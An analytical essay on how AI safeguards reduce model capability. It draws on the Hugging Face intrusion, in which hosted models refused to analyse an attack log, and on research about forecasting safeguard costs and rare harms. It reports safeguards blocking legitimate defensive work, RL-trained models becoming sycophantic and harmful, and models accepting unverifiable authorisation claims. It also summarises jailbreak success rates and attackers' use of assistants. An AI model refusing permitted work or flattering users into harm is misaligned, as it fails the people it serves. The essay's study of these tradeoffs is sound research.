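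Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing them shows the effect of the safeguards unusually clearly. Kelly, writing on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, gives their scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent, and Mythos 5.1, which has lighter safeguards for trusted users, scored 60.9 percent. The stricter safeguards therefore lowered the score by about 5 percentage points, or 8 percent. The full effect of safeguards might be slightly larger, because Mythos still has some.

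### From everyday work to an emergency

Under the weighted-average formula in the first section, safeguards can have a low average block rate and still block almost every request in an emergency. Requests that contain live attack code are rare in everyday work, but they made up most of the analysis of the attackers' log.

Hugging Face did not report how many requests it sent or how many failed, but its decision to give up on the commercial models suggests a block rate far above the everyday one. If it had split the log into batches of 100 actions, it would have sent about 170 requests. A 5 percent block rate would have stopped eight or nine of them, which the team could probably have worked around.

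The four-cell comparison has some of its results, though they come from different models and different tests:

| | Everyday work | The intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Full safeguards | Fable 5.1 scores 55.8% on Terminal-Bench | Fable and Opus block the analysis |
| Same model, lighter safeguards | Mythos 5.1 scores 60.9% | not tried |
| Different, open-weight model | not compared | GLM-5.2 finishes in hours |

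GLM-5.2's success shows that an AI model could do the job, but not how much better or faster Fable or Opus would have done it without the blocks. Because of the safeguards, Hugging Face lost time on failed requests and on setting up the substitute, and its analysis may have been worse. The company has not quantified these effects. There is also no evidence that the blocks let the attackers stay longer or take more.

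A company without suitable hardware might have lost days. One reader of the disclosure asked what such a company should do, and another replied that four small desktop AI computers could run GLM-5.2 well enough. If so, many firms could afford the hardware, but they would need to have it before an attack.

### Does the incident count against safeguards?

Hugging Face wrote that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to test a capable model in advance and keep it ready on their own machines. The case for this advice is partly separate from the safeguards, because the log referred to stolen credentials and a local model kept them inside the company.

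Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further in an interview with Fortune (2026), calling proprietary models dangerous to rely on during an attack and arguing that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, who ignore any guardrails. Wolf called for open-weight models built specifically for defence. Their arguments may be right, but both men have a stake in the question because they run a company whose business is distributing open models.

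The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) drew the strongest conclusion in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. He accepts guardrails against clearly criminal requests, but sees the incident as a clear example of how open models increase safety by making cyber defence easier. In The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, he adds that his team recently had a similar experience. The problem is therefore probably not unique to Hugging Face.

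Ng is right that an open model helped here, but one incident can't show whether open models make the world safer overall. Attackers can also download open models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on the platform in July whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safety training or filters.

When a good open model is available, safeguards on commercial models hinder defenders less but also prevent less harm, because both defenders and attackers can switch to the open model when they are blocked. If open models have almost caught up with commercial ones, as Ng believes, the safeguards matter less to everyone. They matter most for attacks that require the best commercial models, and for defenders who need those same models to keep up.

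The attack is poor evidence that safeguards fail to stop attackers, because OpenAI had turned off its production classifiers for the test. The classifiers might have prevented the intrusion, but they would probably also have kept the test from measuring what it was meant to measure. On Anthropic's cyber tests, classifiers intervene so consistently that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

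Other tests give some idea of how much the safeguards improve safety. SC Media reports that Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task when nobody tried to bypass them. Automated attackers that tried to bypass them across 400 turns, and could go back a step after each block, succeeded 5.4 percent of the time, compared with 56.6 percent against Opus 4.8. Anthropic notes that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real attacks, and that it had not yet seen a successful bypass on more realistic ones.

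Evidence from real attackers is less encouraging, although it concerns older models with weaker safeguards. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* found ten policy blocks in more than 1,000 attacker sessions, and the investigators hit several while building a tool to analyse the logs. None of these figures includes the attacks that safeguards prevented, such as those that people never attempted because they expected a refusal. Without that number, we don't know how much safety is gained for a given loss of capability, even in ordinary conditions.

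### Verified access for defenders

A better classifier can only partly help when a defender's request looks the same as an attacker's, because the request doesn't show who sent it. A user could tell the model that they are responding to an attack, but an attacker could make the same claim. (Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts authorisation claims it cannot check somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.) Developers have therefore begun to verify security workers outside the conversation and relax the safeguards for those they approve.

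OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added levels for people who prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a help page written for GPT-5.5, describes two levels above ordinary access. The first covers most defensive work, including malware analysis. The second provides a specialised model for authorised attacks on a company's own systems. Individuals and organisations can apply, but OpenAI does not promise approval. It considers their identity, intended use and how much they could strengthen security more widely.

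Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | organisations and individuals | two days |
| Red Team Access | authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | organisations | two weeks |
| Specialized Access | tests of critical systems such as power grids | organisations | none |

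Hugging Face's work would now fall under Defense Access, which requires organisations to give their registration details, use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least weekly. Individuals must show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic also keeps participants' data by default to look for misuse, which would have conflicted with Hugging Face's preference for keeping stolen credentials in-house.

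In July the programme had a single tier and did not include Fable or Mythos, so approval could have helped only with Opus and Sonnet. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its own programme after the intrusion and urged other defenders to apply.

Neither company's instructions describe a faster route for an organisation already under attack. A two-day wait is long compared with the intrusion, which lasted only about four days, and Hugging Face finished its analysis in hours. Approval can come sooner. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and approved by its programme within three hours, apparently helped by a public record of security work. But customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider wait about five more business days for Mythos, and a security firm that investigates attacks for its clients needs a separate approval, which takes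 about a week.

Like Waymo's confirmation checks, these reviews could slow down when many people need them. Anthropic's Red Team reviews already take longer than two weeks because of high demand, and an attack on hundreds of companies at once would bring a surge of applications for Defense Access.

Approval doesn't remove every block either. In a September approval letter posted by Fintable (2026), Anthropic warns that legitimate work may still trigger the safeguards. Anthropic also continued to block work on command-and-control infrastructure, the systems attackers use to direct hacked machines, and Hugging Face's log contained traces of such systems. Analysing them is different from building them, but the classifiers in July had failed to make that kind of distinction.

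Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the intrusion, concludes in his SANS article that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Verified access can still be a fallback if a company gets it before an attack and tests it on old attack logs. The test would reveal any remaining blocks while there is time to find another model.

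## Can a cost measured on a benchmark predict the cost elsewhere

Hugging Face had little reason to expect, from the low block rate on everyday requests, that commercial models would reject its log of attack commands. The intrusion mostly just changed the mix of known input types. When a shift does only that, developers can predict the new cost by reweighting the first section's average with each type's new share.

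This is the most favourable case for prediction, and it still often fails, because ordinary benchmarks contain so few of the inputs that matter.

### Five cases in a thousand

Suppose five of a benchmark's 1,000 prompts contain live attack code. Developers run a model with and without a safeguard, and the safeguard causes no failures on those five. If the safeguard's true rate of causing failures on such prompts is p, the chance of seeing none in five is (1 − p)⁵. That chance is 5 percent when p is 45 percent, so at 95 percent confidence the result is compatible with any failure rate up to 45 percent.

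Even a 45 percent failure rate on prompts with attack code would add only 0.2 points to the average cost on the benchmark. If such prompts made up 80 percent of the work, the same failure rate would add 36 points.

| Prompts of the rare type, no failures | Highest compatible failure rate | Cost if they become 80% of inputs | Benchmark size needed at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 36 points | 1,000 |
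| 20 | 14% | 11 points | 4,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 2.4 points | 20,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.8 points | 60,000 |

Deliberately collecting 300 prompts of the rare type takes much less work than drawing 60,000 at random, and reweighting can then correct for their overrepresentation. But researchers have to know beforehand which type will matter. Few researchers report this kind of uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

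Reweighting also assumes that the cost on each type stays the same, but Waymo's confirmation checks each took longer to answer as more cars sent requests for help.

### A line from ordinary to shifted accuracy

Reweighting can't predict accuracy on new kinds of input, but another method may. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers on several new collections of unaltered photographs. Accuracy fell on every collection, but a classifier's ImageNet accuracy predicted its new accuracy well. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles, a linear fit to ImageNet accuracy explained 95 percent of the variation in accuracy among standard models.

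Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similar lines for satellite images from later years and for wildlife cameras in new places, though the wildlife trend was weak for models trained from scratch. The lines are straightest when both accuracies are on the probit scale, which stretches the differences near 0 and 100 percent:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

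Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. Miller and colleagues derive such a line from a simple model in which each class is a round cloud of points. If the shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, the slope a is α/γ. With a slope of 0.7 and b at zero, the line gives:

| Ordinary accuracy (percent) | Shifted accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
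| 95 | 87.5 |
| 90 | 81.5 |
| 80 | 72.2 |

A safeguard that moved a classifier along this line from 95 to 90 percent would lower its score by 5 points in ordinary conditions and 6 under shift. One that moved it from 90 to 80 would lower its score by 10 points and about 9. If all safeguards behaved like this, the drop on a benchmark would predict the drop elsewhere quite well.

### Safeguards that leave the line

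The lines describe models without special protection. Taori and colleagues call a model's height above the line its *effective robustness*. If the unprotected model lies on the line, then

cost under shift = cost predicted by the line − effective robustness of the protected model

The last term is the difficulty, since researchers can find it only by testing the protected model under the shift.

Adversarially trained models were among the notable exceptions to the trend. Two of the tests used video and scored each model on the worst of up to about 20 similar neighbouring frames. On these tests, adversarially trained models scored on average 6.7 and 4.9 points higher than the trend predicted from their ordinary accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet50s were still less accurate than an ordinary ResNet50, by 8.5 points on one test and 0.7 on the other. They scored about 4 points above the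 trend on average, so a forecast from ordinary accuracy would have overstated the cost, putting it at roughly 13 and 5 points.

The prediction error can be even larger for paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes. One adversarially trained model was 22.7 points above the line and 5.7 points more accurate than its unprotected counterpart, so its cost under that shift was negative. On the background tests, many models fell below the line, because adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on backgrounds. Predicting the cost under a shift therefore requires knowing which features the safeguard makes the model use and which of them the shift disrupts.

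The way researchers build a test can also steepen the relation between accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy on that test. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one ResNet50 model misclassified. Among models more accurate than that ResNet50, each extra point on ImageNet went with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. A safeguard that lowered one of these models' ImageNet accuracy by 2 points along the same curve would appear to reduce its ImageNet-A accuracy by at least 16 points. The driving test built from the scenes where PDM-Closed did worst has a similar bias.

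For some shifts, there is no linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues trained many networks to spot tumours in tissue images, and those with 95 percent accuracy in familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 to 95 percent in a new one. The 2-point drop in accuracy that Alhamoud and colleagues measured for a safeguard on the same images is tiny beside that variation. The theory also assumes that the direction of the shift does not depend on the model. An attacker who studies the model and chooses inputs to exploit it breaks that assumption, which is a serious limitation for safety.

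### Language models

There is a similar regularity in language models. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 saved copies of models from various stages of training. A model's loss on one collection of text, which is high when the model finds the right words improbable, predicted its loss on others along a smooth curve. Changing the model's size or design hardly moved the curve, but changing the text it first learned from moved it a lot. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) also found that ordinary loss predicted loss on unfamiliar data better than several geometric properties of the model did. (These were not the angles in Young's theory.)

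Safety training changes the data a model learns from, so it may move the model to a different curve. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied only the original training text, and a few thousand safety examples might have a much smaller effect.

Results on particular tasks can be unpredictable even when loss follows a smooth curve. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets. One model scored 96 percent on its own dataset, 86 percent on a second and 50 percent, no better than guessing, on a third. The researchers then subtracted from each score the part that ordinary accuracy would predict. For some models, doing better than predicted on one unfamiliar dataset went with doing better on another, but for others it went with doing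 worse. A safeguard that passes a test under one distribution shift may therefore fail under a different one.

The failures can be abrupt. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), two models fine-tuned on artificial problems with two reasoning steps solved all problems of that length but almost none with one or three steps. This is an extreme case of narrow training, as with CLIP and ImageNet's classes.

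The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises a more directly relevant experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. Warmth isn't a safeguard, but the experiment makes the same before-and-after comparison, and the benchmarks didn't reveal the large increase in errors.

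How a person accesses a model also affects its benchmark results. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested models on 401 prompts from two safety benchmarks through both the developers' API and the chat website. With web search off, the website's answers were less accurate than the API's. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, which is more than many of the alignment taxes in earlier sections.

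### Do safety scores predict later harm?

The safety gain also has to be predicted, and the evidence that benchmarks can do this is worse. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used reinforcement learning to further train 11 small open models to please simulated users. Half the users rewarded sensible replies, and the other half rewarded short-sighted ones. For example, an aspiring fashion model wanted to hear that smoking was a good way to stay thin. The researchers measured how much more harmful behaviour each model showed towards the second group, then checked whether seven existing safety benchmarks had predicted it.

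Higher benchmark scores mean safer models, so a good predictor would have a strongly negative correlation with harm. These are some of the results, with an asterisk where the correlation is statistically significant:

| Correlation with later harm | Therapy chatbot | General advice | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy benchmark | +0.31 | −0.87* | −0.57 |
| DiscrimEval (discrimination) | −0.64* | +0.57 | +0.65* |
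| BBQ (social bias) | +0.19 | −0.07 | −0.28 |
| Jailbreak resistance | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |
| *Model size* | *−0.84** | *+0.81** | *+0.72** |

The sycophancy benchmark measures how readily a model adopts the user's opinion. It predicted harm very well for general advice, where the model had to infer from a user's tone what the user wanted to hear. It did not predict harm for the therapy chatbot, whose instructions described the user's weaknesses outright. The correlation there was +0.31, which is in the wrong direction, but with 11 models it is compatible with no relation at all. DiscrimEval did correlate with harm in opposite directions in different settings. Only 3 of the 21 benchmark correlations were significant, and about one would be expected by chance.

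The models' behavior before the extra training didn't predict the outcome either. Three of the Qwen models began with no difference between the two groups of users and ended with a large one. Safety training seemed to protect models in the therapy setting, where two 7-billion-parameter models without it became much more harmful than safety-trained models of the same size. These results come from small, older models and simulated users, so the correlations may not hold for current systems.

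Samples this small can also make a tradeoff appear where none exists. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) at first found that models that did less of a harmful task were worse at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. That looks like a familiar tradeoff, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

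R-Judge, one of their benchmarks, has a scoring rule that hides how much a model's caution would interfere with legitimate work. Models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records caught with the share of unsafe labels that are correct. A program that labels everything unsafe would block all legitimate work if used as a safeguard, yet it scores 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69, which beats five of the 21 real models.

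### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A few hundred test prompts may produce no harmful answers even if millions of prompts after release will produce some. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to bridge that gap:

1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p of a harmful answer, which can be far too small to show up in a single try.
2. Convert p to the score −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each is.
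3. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a p of 0.01 percent and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 0.1 percent. Then −log p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. A straight line means it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, to 5.2 and then 3.9. The worst of 10,000 prompts should therefore have a p of about 0.6 percent, and the worst of 100,000 about 2 percent.

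Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined what happens when the test set is unrepresentative. On real user prompts marked as toxic, for all 11 models, the method underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. In another experiment, the prompts were attempts to extract a secret password, and 0.32 percent of them were specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has no such attack about 87 percent of the time, while a set of 891 usually has at least one. When the test set has none, the line describes only the milder prompts,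 so extrapolation doesn't solve the five-in-a-thousand problem.

An outright shift made the forecasts worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family and the later prompts from the others, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They could reduce this error about 59-fold by fine-tuning the model so that its worst failures followed the line, but this training needed samples of the later prompts, which don't exist for an emergency that nobody has seen.

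OpenAI has tested a more direct method, described by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They replay real conversations with an older model up to the user's latest message, let the new model answer, and count the bad answers. For types of prohibited content whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold, the method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests using deliberately difficult prompts. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

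For GPT-5.4, though, the method was no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. One fault was using a browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and the real software. Changes in what users asked would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold, but that estimate covers only everyday use from one release to the next. Replayed conversations would have contained few logs like Hugging Face's, and OpenAI does not expect the method to detect behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

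All three methods forecast harm. Developers could also use them to forecast losses in capability, for instance by defining p as the probability that a model refuses a harmless request, or by replaying the same conversations with a safeguard on and off.

### What a better measurement would contain

A better test would start by measuring the unprotected baseline under shift. Taori and colleagues' equation shows that this measurement is necessary, because the ordinary scores and the line don't determine the protected model's position. The test should also run both models through the same interface, with the same tools and system prompt, because those can change scores by more than the safeguard does.

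The number of inputs matters more here than in an ordinary benchmark, because the result is a difference between two differences. In the first section's example, the safeguard lowered the score by 8 points more under shift than in ordinary conditions. With 1,000 separate inputs for each version in each condition, the margin of error is about 5 points either way. With 97, the number of tasks in AgentDojo, it is about 16, so the 8-point result could easily be chance. Giving both versions the same inputs shrinks the margin considerably, to about 2 points with 1,000 inputs if the safeguard only spoils answers that would have been right.

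A benchmark should include many more inputs that trigger the safeguard than everyday traffic would supply. Researchers can then publish the cost on those inputs separately from how common they are in normal use. A hospital, a security team or a school could each use its own share of such inputs to forecast its own cost. For over-refusal, harmless questions that sound dangerous already serve this purpose. They need harmful counterparts in the same conditions, or the test will measure the safeguard's cost but not its benefit.

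Testing the safeguard at several strengths in both conditions would let researchers compare capability loss at equal protection. Suppose a filter stops 90 percent of attacks at a medium setting in ordinary conditions, but needs its strictest setting to do so under shift. The fair comparison is between the loss at the medium setting in ordinary conditions and the loss at the strictest setting under shift, which a test at one strength would miss. Testing several strengths would also show whether any setting reaches 90 percent under shift.

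When a system acts in steps, tests should measure whole tasks, because small failures can compound and the system can also recover from them. Tests of safeguards that rely on people should include many systems requesting help at once. Results on one shifted dataset may not hold on another, so testing on two or three quite different shifts is more useful than using a larger sample from one.

Some shifts will still be unforeseen, but developers can prepare by running the system without its safeguard in the background on a random sample of live cases and recording what it would have done. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo could have compared what each waiting car would have done without the check to the remote worker's eventual answer. This would have shown how often the check changed the decision, though not whether a crossing would have ended in a crash.
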